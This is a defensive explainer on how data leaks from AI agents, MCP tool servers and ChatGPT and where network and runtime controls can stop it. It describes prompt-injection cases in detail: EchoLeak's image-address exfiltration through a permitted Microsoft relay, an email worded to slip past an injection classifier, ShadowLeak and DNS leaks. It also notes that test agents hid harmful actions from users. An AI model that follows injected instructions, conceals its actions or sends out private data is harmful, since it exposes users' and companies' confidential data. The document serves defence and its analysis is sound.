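# Network and runtime protection for AI models, agents and MCP servers against data exposure

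## How data can leave an agent deployment, and where controls sit

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, a program that repeatedly passes text to the model, executes the tool calls it produces and returns the results. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, source code, customer databases and the open web because without these connections, agents can do little more than chat. The same connections can also carry data to someone with no right to it. Security engineers call this exfiltration, a term used here for accidental leaks as well as theft.

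Protection comes in two broad kinds. Network controls limit which machines may connect to each other and how much data they may send. Runtime controls limit what the agent and its tools may do while they run, such as which files they may open and which tool calls go through. How well either kind works depends on which program opens which connection, so it helps to follow a single request from start to finish.

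### One request, from question to reply

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an internal assistant why order 4417 arrived late. The chat application the employee types into is the harness. It combines the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the question, and a description of every available tool into one block of text. It then sends that text over the internet to the model provider, which runs the model on its own servers. (A firm that hosts a model itself keeps this hop inside its own network.) The model returns text, in this case a structured request to call an order-lookup tool with the number 4417.

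A language model only produces text, so nothing has touched the database yet. The harness's code determines whether to act on that text. If the harness's permission rules allow the call, it passes the call to a client for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The client forwards the call to an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents. The server logs in to the order database with its own credential, runs the query and returns the row. The harness appends the row to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the provider again, now including the customer's name and address. The model writes an answer and the chat application displays it.

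When the employee asked a question, the loop sent a customer's address to an outside company as part of its normal operation, without any attack. The row also contained a delivery note that the customer had typed into a web form, so the model's input now includes text written by a stranger alongside the operator's instructions.

Production systems add more parties, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. These include authorisation servers, which issue access tokens, and the databases, business applications and internal services behind the MCP servers. The foundation notes that trust between these systems often crosses company boundaries.

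### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host, or harness, is the application the user works in. It keeps the conversation, asks the user for consent and enforces security policy. It also creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. Servers provide tools the model can call, data it can read (resources) and reusable templates (prompts). A server receives only what the host passes to it, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

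That isolation separates the server programs but not their text, because one model reads the output of every server and chooses the next call. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, identifies tool descriptions as the weak point. Each server describes its tools in free text that the protocol does not validate, and the model uses those descriptions to choose tools. Text from one server can therefore lead to a call on another, even if the two programs have no contact.

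MCP messages travel in one of two standard ways. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the local transport, in which the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine and the two exchange lines of text over standard input and output. Those messages never cross a network, so no firewall can inspect them. The server usually gets its credentials from environment variables, which the operating system passes to it at startup. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, describes this as the expected arrangement for local servers.

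The other transport, described in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), works over the web. The server runs as an independent process with a single web address, and the client sends it each message as a separate HTTP POST request. Servers must check the Origin header, which shows what website a browser request came from. Otherwise, a web page open in the user's browser could reach a server meant only for that user's machine. A server that runs locally should also listen only on the machine's internal address (localhost). *Streamable HTTP* recommends authentication but does not require it.

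Under the revision of 28 July 2026, each Model Context Protocol request sent over HTTP carries its method in one header and, for a tool call, the tool's name in another. A gateway (a proxy between agents and their models or tool servers) can therefore refuse a tool by name without parsing the message body. The revision also removed the opening handshake and the session that followed it. Previously, a load balancer had to keep sending a client to the same server instance, and the instances had to share a store of sessions, as the protocol's maintainers explained when they published the release candidate. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and any instance can answer it.

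A gateway can reliably enforce policy on request headers only if they match the body. Servers that read the body must reject requests where the two differ, and the gateway should reject requests that use older protocol versions, which don't guarantee a match. Tool arguments stay in the body unless the server's author has marked a parameter to be copied into a header. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore detect that an agent is calling an email tool, but usually can't identify the recipient.

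Other protocol changes affect what clients and servers must do for security. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of requests from servers to clients. A server that needs more information now replies that input is required, and the client repeats its request with the answer attached. Clients must tie stored credentials to the authorisation server that issued them and may not use them with another. A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, a string that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objected that the handle sits in the conversation, where anyone able to read or insert text can get at it. He wants servers to check on every request that the handle belongs to the caller. That seems right, because a string that the model can see is a poor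 secret and the check adds little work.

### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

An attacker could use the delivery note in the order record for indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a database field, so that the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated data theft with it against deployed applications. The attacker needs no access to the chat, only a way to place text somewhere the agent will look. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses this to distinguish indirect attacks from direct ones, in which the malicious text comes from the user.

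*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes prompt injection to how models take in text. Everything a model receives, whoever wrote it, ends up in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model has no reliable way to rank instructions by their source. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database executes user input as a command. Database programmers solved that flaw by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has yet built an equally dependable separation into a language model.

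*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation leading up to the attack and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks work in the wild. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within 139 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent, which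 is not quite true.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave agents a command line and long practical tasks, and planted instructions in the files and program output the agents read. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs as judged by another model and 15.4% by programmed checks. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% on the first measure. I would not apply the average to a current system, because it includes some small and old models, and the strongest ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have since been succeeded by newer versions. On a subset of cases chosen for their high success rate, attacks still worked about 44% of the time against safety classifiers designed for chat. Stricter wording in the agent's instructions cut success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but it hurt some models' ordinary work.

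Prompt injection cannot yet be ruled out, so Willison looked at what else an attacker needs to steal data. He described a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. This kind of theft requires all three, because the agent has to read the attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it out.

The delivery note might tell the assistant to gather other customers' addresses and send them to an outsider. If the assistant can look up only order numbers and dispatch times, it can't get the addresses. If the MCP server strips out free text before it returns a row, the outsider's instruction never reaches the model. If the assistant can't send anything beyond the employee's screen, it may well gather the addresses, but only the employee will see them, and the employee could have looked them up anyway.

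The last remedy does not remove the injection, so the assistant might still give the employee a false answer, or delete a record if it has a tool for that. The trifecta explains only data theft, and it applies to an agent's tools taken together. Willison's main complaint about MCP is that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, which can be dangerous in combination even when each is harmless alone. A single email tool can supply all three parts, since it can read private messages, receive messages from strangers, and send data out.

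In practice, the argument is a reason to restrict how data leaves. An agent is often of little use without private data or outside content. In *OpenAI Help*, a comment on a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests, Willison (2026) called the outbound path by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also prefers fixed rules to filters that rely on a model, because clever text can mislead the filter too. He had earlier dismissed products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, saying that 95% is a failing grade in web security. That is a little hard on filters, which do reduce the number of incidents, but it is the right standard when an attacker can try again.

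### The routes out

Closing the exit is harder than it sounds, because there are many of them, and different programs open them.

Data most commonly leaves an agent deployment in the prompt. On each turn, the harness sends the provider whatever files, database rows and emails the tools have returned. Whether this counts as exfiltration depends on the data and the contract. A hospital is allowed to send patient records to a provider if their agreement covers them, but a doctor is not allowed to paste the same records into a personal account.

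Less obviously, a tool that only fetches web pages can also send data out, because each request transmits the page's address, and the address can contain data. Links and images in the agent's reply can leak data in the same way, but the user's browser or chat application makes the request, either when it loads the image or when the user clicks the link. Network rules around the agent do not apply to requests from an employee's laptop.

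An agent can also leak data through services it is allowed to use. If it has access to a code-hosting site or a shared drive, it can write private data to a place there that outsiders can read. A check on destinations does not catch this, because the service is on the organisation's allowlist (its list of permitted destinations).

MCP servers make their own network connections. Once the harness passes data to a server as an argument, the harness can no longer control where the data goes. The server may forward it because its author designed it to from the start, or because someone covertly added code to do so in a later version. A local server that runs without restrictions can usually reach whatever its user can reach.

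Credentials deserve separate treatment because an attacker who steals a working key can log in from their own computer, bypassing the controls around the agent. A key also fits into a single request, so a limit on traffic volume will not catch it. Of the 56 attack scenarios described by Nguyen and colleagues, 11 concern exfiltration, with examples including environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and other credentials.

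Attackers can also pull data directly from an exposed server, without injection or an agent. An MCP server or model server that listens on a public address without authentication returns its data to anyone who requests it. This mistake is easy to make with MCP because the protocol makes authorisation optional.

An organisation that trains or hosts its own models can also lose the weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a model. Any process with permission to read them can copy them out. Their size helps the defender, because a network device can measure and cap an unusual volume of outgoing traffic.

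Data can leave by most of these routes through accidents as well as attacks. An agent may attach the wrong file or copy a customer's details into a public bug report because that seemed a reasonable step in its task. An administrator may put a test server on a public address and forget it. These cases involve no malicious text, so the trifecta does not describe them and a detector of injected instructions will not catch them. Rules about destinations work whether the leak is accidental or deliberate. Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing content for data such as card numbers and blocks or redacts it. It tends to do better with accidents, because the data leaves in its usual form, whereas an attacker can have it rewritten first. A user may also notice an accidental leak in the agent's reply, but an attacker will try to prevent that, which is why Dziemian and colleagues made concealment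 part of the test.

### Where a control can sit

The harness is the earliest place to intervene. It holds the conversation in plain text, has the user's identity, and receives each tool call before it runs, so it can request approval, check the arguments against a policy or hide links to unknown sites. It can also track where information came from and block a confidential record from flowing into a public message, a technique known as information-flow control. The harness has much less information about what the agent is doing when the agent has a command line. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the agent's only tool was one shell command per turn, which it used to read files, install packages and contact remote services. In that setup, the harness receives a line of code and can only infer its effects.

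In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files, processes and network connections a program can use. These limits apply regardless of what the model has read or how it phrased the command. They also cover child processes, including local MCP servers, if the harness starts them inside the sandbox. Any it starts outside keep the user's full access. The sandbox doesn't interpret the data a program sends, so it can't distinguish an upload of a bug fix from an upload of a customer table if both come from the same program and go to the same place.

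At the network edge, a firewall or outgoing proxy controls which connections may leave. These rules are called egress controls, and their strictest common form is an allowlist. Edge controls cover every machine behind them, including machines nobody has configured, and they still work after an agent has broken out of its sandbox. They can also count the bytes sent. They cannot detect activity that stays on a single machine, and they cannot by themselves distinguish legitimate use of a permitted destination from misuse.

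A gateway sits between agents and the models or tool servers they call, and it authenticates, filters and logs each request. Because it parses the protocol, it can apply rules that a firewall cannot express, for example that the support team's agents may read orders but not change them. The July revision of MCP makes tool calls easier to trace by standardising the names of tracing fields, so one record can follow a call from the host through the MCP server to the services behind it, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes. A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent with an open internet connection can bypass it.

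The service that holds the data is the last control point on the outward path. It matters most when credentials are stolen, because it is the only control point that an attacker with a working key must still pass. The service can issue keys that open one table for one hour, limit how many rows a caller may fetch, and revoke access when activity looks unusual. But checking the key and the query's format will not stop a prompt-injected agent, which presents a valid key and a well-formed query. The service also cannot control what happens to the data after returning it.

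| Route | What opens the connection | Controls in its path |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to the provider | Harness | Harness, gateway to the model, network edge |
| Web request | Harness, or a command the agent runs | Harness, sandbox, network edge |
| Rendered link or image | User's browser or chat application | Display rules in the harness, edge of the user's network |
| Permitted service | Harness, a command or an MCP server | Harness, gateway, the service itself |
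| MCP server's own connection | MCP server | Sandbox around the server, edge of the network it runs in |
| Stolen credential | Attacker's machine | Service that holds the data |
| Exposed server | Attacker's machine | Inbound firewall, the server's own authentication |
| Copied weights | Any process that can read the files | File permissions, sandbox, network edge |

### What encryption hides from the network

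Nearly all of this traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that MCP has no encryption of its own and relies on TLS for confidentiality. A network device between two programs that use TLS can see their addresses, the timing and the amount of data. It can usually also see the server's name, because the client sends it unencrypted when opening the connection. A newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. The device cannot read the rest of the web address, the headers or the content.

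A network device that doesn't decrypt TLS traffic can still enforce a domain allowlist or a bandwidth limit. But it can't tell whether an agent is downloading a public file from a code-hosting site or posting a private one there, except perhaps by size. MCP's new headers don't change this, because they are HTTP headers and TLS encrypts them with the rest of the request. Only a gateway where the encrypted connection ends can use them.

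TLS inspection lets a network device read encrypted traffic by making the device an endpoint of the connection. The organisation installs its own certificate authority on its machines, so they trust any certificate that authority signs. When a program connects to an outside server, the device answers in the server's place with such a certificate, decrypts and reads the traffic, then sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. DLP software can then scan the prompts, tool names, arguments and uploaded files.

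Decrypting traffic to inspect it has considerable drawbacks. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and refuse to connect when the inspecting device presents a substitute. Containers and programming languages often keep their own lists of trusted authorities, and someone has to update each one. The device also handles every password and token in the clear, which makes it an attractive target. A gateway avoids some of these problems because the harness connects to it by name and needs no substitute certificate, but it can inspect only the traffic the harness sends to it.

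Inspection devices can also miss data in traffic that they decrypt. Shen and colleagues warn that network DLP systems often do not inspect the JSON-RPC messages that carry MCP tool calls, so data in those messages can pass through even when it is in plain text. If a program encrypts a file before uploading it, the file stays encrypted after the device decrypts the connection. Traffic between a client and a local MCP server never reaches the device, which can inspect only the connections that the server then makes.

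## ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: closing an assistant's outbound connections

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in February 2026, turns off features through which the assistant can contact outside servers. It addresses the same kind of leak that researchers at the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, stored files and Teams chats, and an outsider could extract private data from it by sending an employee an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in May 2025 and disclosed it in June.

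### EchoLeak and the permitted domain

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material and passed the results to the model, including the outsider's email with its injected instructions. Copilot could not send mail by itself (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the attack sent the data out in the address of an image. If the model writes an image address that includes a line from a confidential file, whoever runs the server at that address receives the line when the browser loads the image.

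*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which the assistant put inbox data into a link using invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links at all. This fix is crude, but it doesn't depend on telling good links from bad ones.

Microsoft instead filtered links and images in Copilot. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers phrased their email as a message to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Another filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The Copilot web page also had a Content Security Policy, which allowed the browser to load images only from listed domains.

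*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reproduced that list, which had about 30 distinct entries, most of them Microsoft's own domains and many covering every subdomain. Such a list works only if the permitted servers don't forward requests elsewhere, but a Teams service on one of the permitted domains would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser therefore sent the private text to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server forwarded it to the outsider. The browser enforced the list correctly, but the list reflected who owned each server, and ownership is a poor guide to whether a server will forward requests.

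Reddy and Gujral recommend a shorter list without wildcards. That would have left fewer services to check, but it would not have helped if Copilot needed the Teams domain for its own images. They also suggest a relay that fetches only addresses the application has signed, which suits this failure better. They based their assessment on public information and did not test any of these defences.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE's public vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence and does not explain the fix. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes the overlooked kinds of links and images from external content before the model reads it, and reportedly lets customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Neither change concerns the relay in Teams.

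Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, SC Media reported. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the flaw reached beyond the vulnerable component and allowed some tampering with data, and the database's score reflects neither judgment. Ravia warned customers that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

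The same assumption failed again in June 2026, when the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. Exploiting it took one click on a genuine microsoft.com link, which ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag, according to The Next Web. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one click data theft tool* reports that the data left through Bing this time. Bing's domain was already on the list Ravia had published a year earlier. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

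### Checking the whole address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying on lists of trusted sites in ChatGPT's ordinary browsing. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the starting domain can miss the final destination. A strict list also blocks so much of the web that users see frequent warnings and learn to click through them.

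Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or image, it instead looks for an exact match for the complete address in OpenAI's index of public web addresses. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds this index, so an address found there is unlikely to contain anything from a private conversation. If the address is missing, ChatGPT either tries a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

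An address like EchoLeak's should fail this check whatever its domain, because the private text in it makes the address new. But the check protects only against data in the address itself, and OpenAI does not claim that it does more. In principle, the pattern of an agent's visits to public pages could reveal a little information, even if each address is harmless by itself.

OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits in deep research, a feature that compiles long reports from many sources, and to page visits in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) presents the mechanism as a backstop, because the model refuses to follow most of the attacks the company knows of. But refusal is not dependable, and one email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests that used a particular user request. When the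 backstop detects a possible leak, ChatGPT may block the transmission or show a warning and let the user decide. The warning appears in the middle of a task, so the user may simply approve the transmission.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

With Lockdown Mode, the user no longer has to make most of these decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. It is optional for all of these accounts. When ChatGPT browses, its requests leave from OpenAI's servers, where a customer's firewall can't block them, so Lockdown Mode is egress control that OpenAI operates for the customer.

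In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so if injected text causes the model to open an attacker's web address containing a customer's name, the attacker's server never receives the name. Because the pages are cached, search results may be out of date or missing, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

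ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web and may not display images in its ordinary replies. This closes the route EchoLeak used, in which the user's browser makes the request. Users can still upload and generate images. The help page does not list clickable links among the restrictions, so users presumably still depend on the address check and its warning for those.

Lockdown Mode disables deep research, which can combine access to a user's mailbox with many web requests that nobody watches. A flaw called ShadowLeak showed the danger in 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers used hidden text in an email to make deep research look up sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and send the data to an outside address. Because OpenAI's servers made the request, it might not have shown up in the user's browser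 or in their company's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode. In the Atlas browser, this mode lets ChatGPT view pages, click and type as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An agent with those abilities can put data into forms and messages as well as web addresses, all from inside the user's browser. A check on addresses would miss text typed into a form on a well-known site.

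Canvas is a workspace in which ChatGPT writes documents and code. Code that runs there can normally contact the internet if the user approves. Lockdown Mode removes the option to approve, so the code cannot connect to the internet and an attacker cannot trick the user into allowing a malicious request.

ChatGPT also cannot download files for data analysis. The address of a download can carry data out, just as a web page's address can. Users can instead download a file on their own computer and upload it, so the model does not choose the address.

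### Connected apps

Apps are harder to restrict because their purpose is to exchange data with other services. On personal accounts and self-managed business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and write actions to outside services when they conflict with its protections. It also disables ChatGPT's finance and shopping features. When the setting reached personal accounts in June, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported that connectors could still read data that ChatGPT had already synced. Limiting connectors to this stored data closes the outbound route, as cached browsing does, because reading it sends no new query to the service.

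Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable apps in company-managed workspaces, because some companies depend on them for essential work. Administrators choose which apps and MCP servers users in Lockdown Mode can reach, and which actions are allowed within each app. If an administrator leaves many apps enabled, data can still leave through them.

OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action by who could see its effects, and its guidance has no low-risk category. It rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk, even reading, presumably because a search sends the query to whoever runs the app. Writing through a trusted app is also high risk if an outsider might see the result, as with a comment on a page that may be public. If only trusted colleagues can see the result, writing is medium risk. Reading from a trusted app is also medium risk. It leaves nothing for an outsider to find,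 but it can bring in confidential data that another enabled feature might leak.

This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Lockdown Mode cannot determine who can read each folder, channel and project that an app can write to, so an administrator has to find out and keep track as people change sharing settings.

### Why OpenAI calls the restriction deterministic

OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as deterministic because it disables the same features regardless of what text the model has read. A classifier instead estimates from the wording whether a text contains an injection, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until the estimate is wrong. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in roughly this way.

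OpenAI wrote in its post on agent design that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which resemble the ways people deceive each other. An email asking an assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system might be genuine in one company and fraudulent in another. A classifier would have to detect the lie, often without the necessary context. Turning off live browsing makes the wording matter much less, because a model deceived by the email still cannot contact the attacker's website.

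Willison welcomed the setting for this reason, but concluded that ChatGPT in its default settings does not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's announcement supports that conclusion. The company wrote that Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely where it cannot provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety, and users without Lockdown Mode continue to use those features. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label, which does not block anything, on some of the riskier ones, such as internet access for its coding agent Codex.

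A fixed rule can still fail if the software does not enforce it on every path out of the application. In November 2026, the security firm Check Point reported that a gap in the application around the model had undone Lockdown Mode's restrictions until OpenAI patched the gap, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* describes a hidden outbound path in ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI had patched on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode. Such gaps are easier to fix than a classifier's errors, because engineers can find a particular path and close it for good, but nobody can list all the ways to phrase a deceptive email.

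OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode cannot guarantee protection against data loss, and that risks remain from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. It expects the setting to reduce the risk "substantially", but gives no measurement in the announcement or on the help page.

Lockdown Mode also does not remove injected instructions from a cached page or an uploaded file, and the model can still follow them. Suppose a buyer uploads a supplier's contract and asks for its unusual terms. Hidden text in the contract could make ChatGPT leave out a penalty clause, and the buyer would get a misleading summary without any data leaving the conversation. Only checking the summary against the contract would reveal the omission.

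### Who should accept the loss of function

Commentators disagree about how much usefulness ChatGPT loses in Lockdown Mode. Willison thinks that restricting the outbound path sacrifices little. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* says that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful, but still recommends the mode to anyone handling sensitive data. Each view is right for some kinds of work. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries loses very little, while an analyst who follows today's news, or an assistant who books travel through agent mode, loses the main reason for using the product.

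In February, OpenAI said that it had designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. By June it was also offering the setting to individuals who wanted a more cautious setup for sensitive information. The Decoder found that OpenAI's help page then described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk". OpenAI has since replaced that sentence with one calling prompt injection a known security risk for systems that process untrusted content.

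Lockdown Mode is most useful to people who have the other two parts of the trifecta, private data and exposure to text from strangers. A journalist with confidential sources who asks ChatGPT to read unsolicited documents has both. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, with no apps connected, has little that an attacker would want and would mostly notice the missing images and outdated search results.

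Many people do both kinds of work, and OpenAI lets users with personal accounts turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat. This is convenient, but an attacker could try to influence the user's decision, for example by injecting a message that the task needs live access. Lockdown Mode also does not change ChatGPT's memory, which can carry details from one conversation into another, so a fact mentioned in a protected chat could come up later in an unprotected one. Users who switch back and forth would be safer restricting memory too and keeping confidential files out of chats with live access.

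Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. Programmers often need an agent to download software packages and consult current documentation, and cached pages and manual uploads would not easily replace that access. OpenAI instead lets them turn on internet access in Codex and restrict it to chosen domains.

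## Coding agents behind a domain allowlist: what it blocks and what it costs

Coding agents use a command line to install packages, run tests and fetch documentation. Any of those commands can open its own network connection, and telling the model to avoid certain sites has no effect on a script that it runs without reading.

Some teams give the agent a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. An automated search found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass, because there are too many ways to write the same command. A domain allowlist restricts connections instead, regardless of which command opened them. Researchers have given this approach little attention. Of the 39 papers on agent execution security that Rashidi surveyed, one was about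 controlling outbound traffic.

### How a request gets out

A typical setup blocks direct connections from the sandbox and routes permitted ones through a proxy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system enforces the block. On Linux, each sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the outside. On macOS, the system's sandboxing framework by default refuses every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and common tools such as curl and npm read its address at startup from environment variables that Claude Code sets.

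Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent to fix the code that reads delivery dates, and the agent tries to install a Python library. The package installer, pip, requests a connection through the proxy to pypi.org, the public index of Python packages. The proxy finds the name on its allowlist, looks up the address, opens a connection and relays the encrypted data without reading it. The index directs pip to a file on another host, files.pythonhosted.org, and the proxy repeats the check. If the administrator listed only pypi.org, the install fails when pip tries to download the file.

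The agent then runs the project's tests, and one of them tries to send a report to a statistics server that isn't on the allowlist. The proxy returns error 403 ("forbidden") and never contacts the server. If the test ignores the proxy settings and tries to connect directly, the operating system blocks the connection. Without that block, the allowlist would apply only to programs that use the proxy.

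The block also stops some legitimate programs. Plain ssh and most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so under Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to a permitted host. Developers can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then has the user's full access to files and the network.

Packages often run their own setup code during installation. In a well-built sandbox, the restrictions on pip also apply to that code and anything it starts, so a malicious package can't escape them by launching another program.

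### Names, addresses and lookups

A program can also use a numeric IP address instead of a hostname. If it tries to connect without going through the proxy, the connection fails like any other direct connection. If it sends the request through the proxy, no domain rule matches the address, and a strict proxy refuses the request unless the administrator has listed that address.

Replacing the proxy with a firewall that lists the permitted services' IP addresses is unreliable because large services change their addresses frequently. When PyPI's addresses change, installs fail until someone updates the rule, and in the meantime an old address may be reassigned to someone else. Many unrelated websites also share addresses on the same delivery network, so a rule that allows one also allows the others. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an example container for its coding agent Codex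 that includes an allowlist firewall, and calls the firewall a starting point. Anyone who relies on it for isolation should refresh the addresses as DNS records expire, or use a firewall that follows DNS.

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses, can also leak data. A lookup travels from server to server until it reaches one that answers for the domain, and if the name contains data, whoever runs that server can read it. A sandbox that blocks every web connection but still forwards lookups can therefore leak data. The security firm BeyondTrust found this problem in a code interpreter that was supposed to have no internet access, according to SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*. The fix is to let only the proxy perform lookups, and only for names on the allowlist. Claude Code's proxy works this way, which is why a program that tries to bypass it may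 report that it could not resolve the host.

Vercel, which sells sandboxes built on small virtual machines, says untrusted code doesn't need to break out of its virtual machine if the designers overlooked one network path.

The proxy must also check the address that a permitted name resolves to, because the domain's owner chooses that address. It could belong to a machine inside the company or to the metadata service where cloud servers fetch their credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to that metadata service, but it allows permitted names that resolve to a company's private network. Codex's proxy also blocks private addresses, unless the user makes an exception. Codex's stricter rule seems the better default, since the user can make an exception for any internal server the agent needs.

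OpenAI warns that its check reduces but does not eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, in which a domain name's address changes after the check. The full fix is to restrict the connection to the address the proxy checked.

Another weakness is that a proxy has to rely on the hostname the program gives it if it does not decrypt traffic. Some hosting networks serve many sites through the same machines, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach a host outside the allowlist. It advises customers who need stronger guarantees to use their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, though this brings the usual drawbacks of TLS inspection.

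### What the restrictions cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such restrictions hinder agents in *Permission Denied*, a study funded by Accomplish AI. They ran 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Claude models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build and the rest in the Terminus-2 harness. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction.

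At the open level, the agent ran as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine, and had unrestricted network access. At the middle level, it ran as an ordinary user with the same network access. The researchers based the strictest level on a US government catalogue of security controls. This level added the network allowlist, made the system directories and most of the home directory read-only, and removed the remaining ways for a program to gain privileges. Agents could still write to their workspace, temporary directories and caches.

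Davidovich and colleagues designed the file restrictions to prevent tampering, so they did not stop agents from reading anything. If a readable file contained a password, only the network restrictions could prevent an agent from sending it out.

The researchers adapted the 205-domain allowlist from the default list for Claude Code on the web. It covered the main package sources, code-hosting sites and cloud providers. It included PyPI and the JavaScript package registry npm, but not Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The model provider's address was always open because the agent could not run without it.

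The researchers did not tailor the allowlist to the benchmark. The reference solutions for 36 of the tasks needed the network and used 30 domains. Only nine of those were on the list, and the researchers did not add the other 21. An agent could usually find the same material on a permitted host, for example by installing R packages from the conda-forge channel when R's own archive was blocked.

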